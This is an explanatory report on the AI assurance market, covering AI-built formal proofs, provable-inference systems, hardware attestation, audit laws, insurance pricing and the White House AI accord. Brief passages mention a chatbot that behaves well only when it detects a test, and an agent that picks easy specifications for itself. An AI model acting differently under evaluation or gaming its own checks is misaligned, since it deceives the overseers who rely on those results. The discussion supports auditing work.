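That article also describes how far AI has reduced the labour. In a project with its partner Theorem, Anthropic had Claude write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after Claude had fixed bugs in them. One result, for a RISC-V chip library, shows that test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error, as long as they run as a single thread and the input stays below a set size. Attackers often exploit memory errors,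 but a program without them can still compute the wrong answer.

Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, went further and automated the whole process, from studying the code to writing the specifications and proving them. On three codebases, the system produced over 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The bugs are better evidence of its value than the number of theorems, because an agent that writes its own specifications can pick easy ones.

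Investors expect the cost to keep falling. The start-up &Truth came out of stealth on October 29, 2026 with $70 million in seed funding. Its founders are Clark Barrett of Stanford, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore and Chris Hsu, a former managing director at the investment firm Citadel. Ullrich (2026), who helped design Lean, announced that he had joined as "Chief Lean Officer". Kim (2026) reports in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* that the company did not disclose its investors' names or its valuation.

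&Truth argues that AI speeds up proof-writing by 100 times or more and that its own automation adds another factor of 100, according to TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*. A combined factor of 10,000 would cut the 20 person-years for seL4 to about four hours. The speedup was much smaller in one of Sergey's own projects. Lean (2026) reports that he verified a safety checker for Move, a programming language for blockchains, with Claude's help. The 39,000 lines took 27 working days, four or five times faster than the estimated five to six months without AI. The Claude models he used are now old, and the gain may be much larger today, but he still had to supply the new proof strategies himself. At its launch, &Truth had no public product or customer.

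Even if proofs were free, nobody could prove that the X-ray model itself is correct, because nobody can write a specification of what an abnormal lung looks like in pixels.

### Proving which model gave an answer

A customer who uses an AI model over the internet sees only its answers. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists ways the provider can save money unnoticed: substituting a smaller model, compressing the advertised one, dropping part of the customer's text, cutting reasoning time or reusing an old answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, an open-source prototype that lets a provider prove which model produced an answer.

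The provider first runs the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, through a cryptographic procedure and publishes the short result, called a commitment. Nobody can feasibly find different weights that fit the same commitment. After answering a request, the provider recomputes the answer, records each multiplication and rounding step, and generates a proof that those steps used the committed weights. The customer's computer then checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer. FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge, which means they reveal nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the claim, but they do not hide the model's architecture.

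An ordinary computer can do this check even though the model itself needs expensive chips. Freivalds' check, an algorithm from the 1970s, shows how checking can be cheaper than recomputing. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying matrices A and B gives C, and each has 5,000 rows and columns. Redoing the multiplication the ordinary way takes 5,000³, or 125 billion, small multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random list of 5,000 numbers, r, and test whether

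A(Br) = Cr.

This takes only 75 million multiplications. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime number p and C is wrong anywhere, the test passes with probability at most 1/p, or about one in two billion for a prime near two billion. The provider must fix C before it learns r, or it could construct a wrong answer that passes. FlashProve and similar systems apply more elaborate tests of this kind to a record of the computation that the checker never sees in full.

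Anthropic's team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026) compares the results with those of VerInf, an earlier open-source system, on the same model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) tested another recent system, also called Sable, on the smaller Qwen2.5-32B.

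| | VerInf | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the model | 400 billion | 400 billion | 32 billion |
| Text in one proof | 1,000 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Time to prove | 14.3 hours on a small DGX Spark computer | 58 seconds on one H100 chip, or 223 seconds for 24 requests | 92.5 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000 chip |
| Size of the proof | 93.6 GB | 19 MB | 141 MB |
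| Time to check | 17.7 hours | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |

The hardware differs too much for an exact comparison, but a customer could realistically download and check a FlashProve proof, which was hardly true of VerInf's. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests (Pogorelec 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*), after which the provider needs a new one.

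FlashProve's proofs take about 72 times as much chip time as running the model, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* put the slowdown for the best such proofs at thousands of times. The factor of 72 uses a demanding baseline, the phase in which a server processes a finished text all at once. Writing a reply token by token takes more chip time, so the ratio for a whole conversation would probably be lower.

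The overhead is less daunting in dollar terms. Solberg estimates that a Sable proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. That is too expensive for every chatbot reply, but an auditor can check a sample. If a provider substitutes another model in 1% of its replies, 300 randomly chosen replies will include at least one substitution about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Those 300 proofs would cost about $19. This works only if the provider records all its replies before it learns which ones the auditor will pick.

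Sable has low overhead partly because its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open-weight models.

FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens, roughly a page and a half of text, while many transcripts in METR's investigation ran to millions of tokens. By default, each proof checks only that the first token after the prompt was the model's top choice. An optional mode checks every token of a reply in about the same time, but against a looser standard. Solberg, who has a rival system, adds that FlashProve doesn't check the random sampling that chatbots use to vary their replies, and that a reply somebody cut short will still pass. The proof arrives after the answer, so a customer could act on a tampered reply before discovering the tampering.

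The software may contain errors. FlashProve's developers proved in Lean that the protocol works as intended, but Pogorelec reports that they do not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. Someone has to read the formal statements and compare them with the paper and the code.

Rounding causes a more basic difficulty. AI models normally use floating-point numbers, and rounding can make their results vary slightly with the software or with how a server groups its requests. FlashProve and Sable therefore prove the output of an integer version of the model, which sometimes gives different answers. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. At that rate, if each position were independent, a 100-token reply would fully match the original less than one time in a million. Models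 usually give their top choice of token a higher probability in their own replies than in Wikipedia text, so full matches would be more common than that, but long replies would still diverge.

So a provider that wants exact proofs has to serve the integer version, and an evaluator should test that version too. Song's design tries to avoid this by checking random pieces of the original floating-point computation and allowing for small rounding errors. This check is less strict, and at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Song chose those settings to catch wholesale substitution. Lowering the share that a provider could skip to a tenth makes a proof 6.6 times as expensive.

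### Hardware attestation

With hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software a machine started. The chip contains a secret signing key, and the manufacturer vouches for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature is genuine.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes how this could protect a model. As a server starts, a security chip measures each stage and produces a hash, a short fingerprint of everything that loaded. The server sends the hash to a separate key server, which holds the keys that decrypt the model's weights. The key server releases the keys only if the hash matches software that Anthropic's engineers have reviewed, so a server with altered software could not decrypt the weights it received.

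The signed statement shows that a genuine chip started software with a particular fingerprint and settings, such as debugging turned off. It identifies the model only if that software also measures the weights before loading them. The customer also needs evidence that the answer came from that machine, since a provider could have one server attested and answer from another. Encryption can provide that evidence. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes services that encrypt the customer's prompt so that only the attested machine can read it.

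A chip could also sign a record of how long it ran and whether it was training or serving a model. Regulators could use such records to enforce a limit on training. But records from known chips don't cover chips that a company has hidden. 孙 raises a similar objection to FlashProve, that proof a company ran a model for customers doesn't rule out that it was also training another. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools for verifying a training pause are not ready to deploy.

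Attestation takes much less computing than a cryptographic proof, because the chip signs a short statement instead of proving every multiplication. But it requires more trust from the customer. Song notes that attestation relies on the chip maker's keys and firmware, and on the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use. An attacker who extracted a signing key could sign statements about machines that don't exist. An attacker who could alter memory after start-up could change what the machine does without changing the signed fingerprint.

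Physical access makes such attacks easier, and the people with physical access usually work for the provider or its data centre. A customer who distrusts the provider therefore relies on hardware the provider may control. The protections on Nvidia's H100 do not cover sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Anthropic's design leaves building security to its computing suppliers, because not all AI chips fully support this kind of protection yet.

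### Is the deployed model the one that passed the audit?

Suppose an assessor tests the hospital's X-ray tool in March and finds that it flags 96% of abnormal scans. The tool runs in the vendor's cloud. In June the vendor compresses the model to save money, and it then flags only 88%. The audit report is still correct about the March version, but the hospital is now relying on it for a model that no outsider has tested.

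To prevent this, the assessor can include the model's fingerprint in its report. It should calculate the fingerprint from the weights itself, or ask for a proof with every test answer. Otherwise the vendor could submit one model for testing and supply the fingerprint of another.

Formal verification could then show that the vendor's loading program rejects any weights that do not match the report. That wouldn't stop the vendor from running a different program, so the hospital also needs attestation to show which program started. Even with both, the hospital has to trust the chip maker and whoever guards the servers.

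A cryptographic proof with each reading would make that trust unnecessary. This may be practical here, because an X-ray model is usually thousands of times smaller than Maverick. Solberg notes that researchers built proofs for convolutional networks, a common design for image models, before they turned to language models.

The fingerprint has to cover the settings as well as the weights. An X-ray tool usually gives each scan a score and flags those above a threshold, so raising the threshold would make it miss more abnormal scans even if the weights stayed the same. For a chatbot, the settings include hidden instructions and the amount of reasoning allowed.

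*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a research workshop, describes proving which version of a model is running as technically tractable and commercially useful. For example, a hospital could compare the fingerprint of the model it uses in June with that of the model tested in March. If they match, it can apply the March results, and otherwise it needs a new test. Audits at the two highest AI Assurance Levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, may need this kind of evidence.

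A fingerprint match does not show whether the model is safe. One of the X-ray tools in the first section caught only 47.0% of abnormal scans, yet its vendor could prove beyond reasonable doubt that a hospital was running that tool. An unchanged model can also perform worse on new patients or new machines. A chatbot that behaves well only when it detects a test has the same weights in the test and in use, so its fingerprints will match.

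### Who would buy these products now

Formal verification sells best where one bug can lose a lot of money at once. The London start-up Sequent has raised $2.2 million, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*. Tech.eu's *Anthropic backer Jaan Tallinn backs Sequent* (2026) reports that the company will start with smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. These programs are fairly short, and thieves can empty them within minutes. The audit firm Asymptotic already uses a formal prover in its reviews of contracts on the Sui blockchain, though Sui acknowledges that such proofs can't replace an audit. AI developers are plausible customers too, particularly for verifying the software meant to keep agents inside a test environment.

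Provable inference has hardly any market yet. Anthropic's FlashProve is free but not ready for ordinary use. The start-up Attestable has reported 53 tokens per second for a smaller model on one H100, but noze found in August that outsiders could not rerun its tests. The first buyers may be AI developers who want to protect themselves, since a proof can also reveal that an intruder or a rogue employee has tampered with a model's replies.

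Auditors who already have the weights may not need zero-knowledge proofs. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) proposes a check that takes less computation, comparing compact fingerprints of a model's internal activity. The check is approximate and requires access to the model, which an evaluator working in the developer's offices could have. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth the extra computation mainly for people who will never see the weights, such as a hospital using the model.

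Phala, NEAR AI and Venice already sell attestation to customers who want to keep their prompts private, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing something similar. The market is small. Miller estimates that these providers carry at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass each day through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. OpenRouter also recently disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, after a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. The disconnection alone doesn't show where any leak occurred, but customers can't treat attestation as a guarantee of privacy.

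Lucid Computing, a fifteen-person company, raised $13 million in November 2026 to sell signed records of where a model ran. Its natural customers are organisations that have promised to keep data within a country or region. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) questions whether buyers who need such proof will pay for it. For now, customers buy attestation for privacy and location. Once a provider installs it for those reasons, adding the fingerprint of the audited model would cost little. A hospital is more likely to get the evidence that way than by paying for it separately.

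## Who requires assurance: laws, insurers, buyers and AI developers

Companies pay for AI assurance because a law requires it, an insurer offers better terms to companies that test well, their customers ask for it, or they themselves have publicly promised to get it. These sources of demand differ in when assessors get paid and how closely they can examine the AI system.

### Which laws require an outside auditor

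Most AI laws make companies document their own practices, and few make them pay an outsider to check.

| Law | Must the company hire an outside assessor? | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | Audits from January 1, 2028 |
| California SB 53 | No | Since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No | From January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually not | From December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
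| New York City Local Law 144 | Yes, within the year before using a hiring tool | Enforced since July 2023 |

In 2026, Illinois passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, becoming the third state to regulate large AI developers and the first to require audits, as the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audit requirement covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Only a handful of companies worldwide meet both conditions.

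According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor's main task is to judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act. Much of the Act concerns the frontier AI framework, a document in which the developer sets its own thresholds for catastrophic risk and describes how it will stay within them. Catastrophic risk means the risk that a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. Because the developer writes the framework, the Illinois audit resembles the check of a release promise in the second section, and a company with a lax framework could pass.

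The Act entitles the auditor to see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may make the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. In a signed report, the auditor must describe any material deviations from the Act, assess the company's internal controls and explain the method. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

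The definition of deployment in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* should also help evaluators, because it excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for research or evaluation. The duty to publish a transparency report applies before deployment, so a developer can give an unreleased model to a tester without publishing a report first.

Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The fine is a weak reason to comply, because $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in scope, and a thorough audit could cost more. Embarrassment is probably a stronger reason, because so few companies are in scope that journalists will notice a missing report.

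The Illinois Act will require only a few developers to pay for audits, starting in 2028. Some may spend money sooner. Latham & Watkins advises developers to start looking for auditors now, because accountants may lack expertise in AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience. A federal standard could also displace the state's, because the Act lets developers comply instead with federal rules that the state agency has designated as substantially equivalent.

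California and New York require nearly the same frameworks and reports as Illinois, but not the audit. Their laws require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but a developer that makes little use of them can comply by saying so. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats the audit requirement as the dividing line between disclosure and independent verification. A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. It adds that the state still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

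Disclosure laws may still help auditors indirectly, although publishing a framework doesn't by itself create paid work for them. AI companies rarely make structured claims that an outsider can confirm or refute, as Cotra complained. A published framework with thresholds and procedures is at least a start on such claims, and a company that ignores its framework risks a penalty.

### Self-assessment in the EU

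The EU's AI Act requires a company to complete a conformity assessment before selling a "high-risk" system. The assessment must show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring, credit scoring and education, the company carries out the assessment itself.

The main exception on the list is biometric identification and similar systems. Their providers need a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved, unless they have fully applied the relevant European standards. AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate follows those products' procedures. For example, EU medical-device law generally requires a notified body for diagnostic software like the X-ray tool, so its vendor would have to pay an outside assessor even without the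 AI Act.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, moved them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). This delays an already modest source of work for assurance firms. Companies will buy advice and software to prepare their self-assessments, but a bank that has assessed its own credit-scoring model doesn't have to obtain an independent opinion.

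Frontier models fall under a different part of the Act. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, commits signatories to using independent external evaluators for models that pose systemic risks. It allows exceptions, such as when a developer shows that its model is similar to one already found safe, or when the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

### New York City's hiring law

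New York City's Local Law 144 is the best available test of what happens when a government requires audits and does little else. Employers in the city may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool recommends 40 of 200 men and 30 of 200 women, the rates are 20% and 15%, and the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, although the tool may be illegal under other laws. The auditor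 also doesn't have to check whether the tool picks good employees.

An employer can also decide that the law doesn't apply to its tool. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which the city's rules define narrowly. The tool's output must be the only factor in a decision, outweigh every other factor or override a human conclusion. An employer whose recruiters make the final decision can conclude that its tool isn't covered, and it doesn't have to tell anyone.

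*Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues, looked at how employers used this freedom. 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant would, for audit reports and notices. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

Those figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law, because some may have used no such tool and others may have decided that theirs was out of scope. An outsider cannot tell these employers from ones that ignored the law, a condition Wright and colleagues called "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8. That could mean that hiring tools are mostly fair, but employers with poor results could also have easily withheld them.

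The city's enforcement was just as weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department relied on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The city's helpline misrouted 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made about hiring tools. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

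Low complaint numbers are unsurprising, since an applicant who gets a rejection email has no way to know that software made the decision. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation, though each day of use can count as a separate violation.

So the law created some customers, but far fewer than the number of large employers in New York would suggest, and they bought a shallow product. Illinois has avoided the worst of these weaknesses. It uses computing power and revenue to determine which companies are in scope, so a company can't exempt itself by describing its product differently. It also requires large developers to register with the state. But like New York City, Illinois sets no passing mark for what people care about, which in its case is how dangerous the models are.

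### Bills in Congress and California

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but they would affect private assurance firms very differently.

The FRONTIER Act, from the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, is the most promising for assurance firms. It would embed outside evaluators in AI companies, and OpenAI supports it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Microsoft and Anthropic have floated similar ideas, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has his own proposal for embedding evaluators. Broadband Breakfast says the questions for the next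 Congress include who would license the auditors and who would pay them.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Civil servants might then do the evaluations that private firms hope to sell, unless the government hired contractors. But the draft would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, and companies usually want insurance against new liabilities.

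Miranda Bogen, who runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, argues that outside testers can't change what companies do "without a complementary suite of tools". A paper she co-wrote in September also warns of capture, in which a regulator or auditor comes to serve the industry it checks, and of "regulatory moats", rules that only established companies can afford to follow. Such rules might benefit assurance firms for a while, since established companies can pay for their services, but the firms would end up with very few clients.

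California could act sooner than Congress. In November, Broadband Breakfast reported that the state's governor wanted action within 30 days on bills that would require outside oversight of large AI developers and let the state order emergency shutdowns.

### How an insurer prices AI risk

Assurance firms are interested in insurers because insurers lose money when an assessment is wrong. An insurer finds out about a poor assessment through the claims it receives, while a regulator that accepts a poor audit may never find out.

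The basic price of a policy is

premium = expected loss + margin for uncertainty + expenses and profit.

The expected loss is the chance of a claim multiplied by its size. Car insurers can estimate it reliably from past claims. An insurer covering an AI agent that handles refunds may have almost no past claims to work from, and the agent may run on a model released last month. The insurer then has to charge for the possibility that its estimate is badly wrong.

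Here is a hypothetical example. A company wants cover for one kind of accident, which would cost $2 million. The insurer thinks the chance of it happening in a year is somewhere between 2% and 8%, and takes 5% as its best estimate. It wants to charge enough to break even if the true figure turns out to be 8%. Leaving out expenses and profit:

- The expected loss is 5% of $2 million, or $100,000.
- The margin is the extra 3%, or $60,000.
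- The premium is $160,000.

Now the company pays for an audit. The auditor confirms that the agent cannot issue large refunds without a human's approval, and tests how often customers can trick it. The insurer uses the results to narrow its range to between 4% and 6%. The expected loss is still $100,000, but the margin falls to $20,000 and the premium to $120,000. The company saves $40,000 a year even though the audit found the agent no safer than the insurer had assumed. That saving would easily justify a $15,000 audit, but a $100,000 audit would need other benefits to justify it.

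If the audit had instead pointed to a range of 6% to 8%, the expected loss would be $140,000 and the margin $20,000. The premium would stay at $160,000, and the company would have wasted the audit fee. Companies that expect bad results will therefore decline the audit unless the insurer insists on it.

The weak step in the example is the assumption that an audit narrows the range. An insurer counting claims would need roughly 1,800 similar companies, each insured for a year, to get from "2% to 8%" to "4% to 6%", and an auditor has no such record. The auditor can report that testers tricked the agent in 3% of attempts, but somebody still has to guess how many real customers will try and how many of the resulting mistakes will end in a claim. Until insurers have claims from companies that auditors tested beforehand, any discount depends mostly on the underwriter's judgement.

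Correlated claims increase the insurer's risk further. If 100 companies buy this policy and their accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about five claims, or $10 million, in a typical year. But if all 100 use the same underlying model, one fault could cause 100 claims at once and cost $200 million. The average cost is the same in both cases, but the second could bankrupt the insurer. Auditing one company's agent does little to reduce this risk, because the fault lies in a model that the company neither built nor controls.

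An insurer faced with missing data and correlated losses can refuse the risk. *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts* (Financial Times, November 2025) reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at the time. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

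An exclusion does not create work for auditors by itself, but it makes a company aware that it carries a risk it may have thought was insured. Some of these companies will then look for specialist cover.

### Cover that depends on testing

One type of specialist insurance policy always requires a test of the AI system. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began to offer cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays for losses when an AI system performs worse than it did at first. A chatbot whose rate of correct answers fell from 95% to 85% could trigger a payment. Nobody could show that performance had fallen without an initial assessment, so every policy of this kind includes a paid evaluation.

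The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, that covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. A company that wants the certificate has an auditor review its controls and has its agents put through adversarial tests, for example to see whether they leak customer data or invent refund policies. The results affect the terms on which the company can buy insurance. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced in early 2026 that it had obtained insurance this way.

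*Schellman CEO* (2026), an opinion piece by Desai in Fortune, describes a joint offering from AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. The offering combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a long-established examination of how a service company protects data, and includes quarterly retests of the AI agents. These retests are the most useful feature for an assurance firm because they provide steady revenue.

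UL Solutions, the product-safety company, is an encouraging precedent. It began in the 1890s as a laboratory for testing electrical equipment, with support from fire insurers. The comparison with AI is limited, though, because those insurers had many fires to learn from, and a light fitting did not change after passing its test, as an AI system can.

Cyber insurance is a more recent and less encouraging precedent. After heavy losses from ransomware around 2020, insurers began to demand specific protections, such as a second login step, but mostly checked for them by questionnaire. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy, saying the customer had answered the question about login security incorrectly. Insurers have less need of auditors when they can cancel a policy over a wrong answer. AI insurers could also rely on questionnaires for small policies, and pay for real testing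 only where a single claim would be very large.

Insurance already brings assurance firms some paying customers, mostly companies that sell AI agents to other businesses. The thoroughness of the assurance work depends on how much the insurer stands to lose. If the organisation that sets the standard earns commission on policies while other insurers pay the claims, it has much less reason to want strict tests than advocates of insurance usually assume.

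### What buyers ask for

No general law requires SOC 2 reports, but many software companies buy them because corporate customers won't sign contracts without one. Assurance firms hope that customers will also demand assurance for AI, and this has started to happen. Microsoft includes ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard described in the second section, in its requirements for some suppliers of AI systems.

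The vendor usually pays for an assessment because it can spread the cost across its customers. Suppose a proper assessment of the X-ray tool costs $60,000 and a hospital pays $40,000 a year to use the tool. No hospital would commission the assessment alone, but if the vendor has 50 hospitals as customers, the cost comes to $1,200 for each, or 3% of one year's price. The vendor will spend the money only if enough hospitals accept the same report. If each hospital sends its own questionnaire, the vendor will hire someone to answer the questionnaires instead of commissioning an assessment.

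A shared report also leaves out how the tool performs on a hospital's own machines and patients, which is what the hospital most needs to know. To find out, the hospital has to run a local test or pay somebody to run one. But a purchasing department has to meet a requirement for an "independent assessment", and the cheapest document that meets it will often do. Procurement is therefore likely to produce many sales of standard certificates and fewer of deep evaluations.

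Governments are large buyers too, but they tend to do their own checking. In 2025 the White House budget office told US federal agencies, in memorandum M-25-21, to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to assess its effects, but it did not require them to hire an outside auditor. The Commerce Department signed agreements in May 2026 to test frontier models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials wanted to understand the security implications before the models reached the market. Because the government does this testing itself, developers get an outside opinion without hiring an assurance firm.

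A federal framework for evaluating models could have given private firms criteria to test against. The administration reviewed one with AI companies in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to Fortune (2026). Under the president's executive order, the framework is not a licence or a permit. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". The secrecy is the bigger problem for assurance firms, because they cannot audit against criteria they haven't read. Voluntary criteria can still support an assurance business, as SOC 2 shows.

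### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The nearest deadline for hiring an auditor comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a promise that President Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026. The administration now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

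The document runs to two pages, one of them for signatures. It calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from breaking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes problems.
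3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

Large companies arrange their financial controls in much the same way. The third layer concerns the company's controls, so it is more like an organisational audit than a test of a model. But the words "or evaluator" could cover a firm that only tests models, and an evaluator could reasonably check a control by attacking it.

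The accord creates no legal duty, though it mentions that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

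Promises of this kind have a poor record. In 2023 seven American companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Some called for third-party oversight, but O'Brien and Miller, reporting for the Associated Press, noted that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Three years later the accord left the same questions open.

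At a meeting on December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for the goals of the "nonbinding accord", a description that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes from the news site Semafor. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and its board committee should aim to meet.

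This should produce up to six contracts within a month, a year before Illinois requires any. It is much less clear how much work they will involve. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that the companies only "will aim" to meet the commitments, that there are no clear penalties for missing them, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the new controls should monitor. The December deadline also applies only to hiring an auditor, and there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. A company could therefore meet the commitment by signing a contract for a narrow review on December 31, even if it did not receive the report until 2028. Anthropic, which already works with METR and has a contract with Accenture, may not need to hire anyone new.

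Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, objects that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. For example, an assessor might review controls it helped design, or leave out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods and independent reviews of the assessors' own work, with accreditation where appropriate. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from such rules, but the accord does leave these points open. Illinois, by comparison, requires demonstrated competence, forbids financial interests between auditor and developer, and specifies what the report must contain.

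The first contracts could fill part of that gap. The six companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and Faisal reports that the task force will now deal with them through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. If they settle on common terms for an audit in early 2027, auditors will probably use those terms in Illinois the following year, and the companies being audited will have written much of the first draft of them.

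## How large the market is and who has invested

The White House accord could produce six audit contracts by the end of 2026. One widely repeated forecast puts the global market for AI assurance technology at $276 billion in 2030. These figures describe very different businesses, and most published estimates of the market's size depend on which business the author meant.

### Narrow and wide definitions

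Narrowly defined, the market consists of third-party assessments, such as Irregular's tests of how well frontier models can hack and Schellman's audits against ISO/IEC 42001.

Wider definitions add four kinds of product:

- Governance software. JetStream's product maps which AI agents are running in a company, what data they use, who is behind each action and what it costs, according to Fortune (2026).
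- AI security. Lakera's software, for example, blocks attacks on AI systems while they run.
- Model rankings. LMArena shows visitors two anonymous answers to the same question, asks which is better and ranks the models by the votes.
- Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Goodfire builds tools for this.

An auditor could use any of these, but most customers buy governance and security products to check or protect themselves. Including such products in the assurance market is a bit like including accounting software in the market for financial audits. LMArena is harder to place because it assesses other companies' models, though only by which answers people prefer.

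Some firms operate both inside and outside the narrow market. Gray Swan tests other companies' models and also sells software that protects AI systems from attack, so only its accounts could show how much of its revenue belongs in the narrow market.

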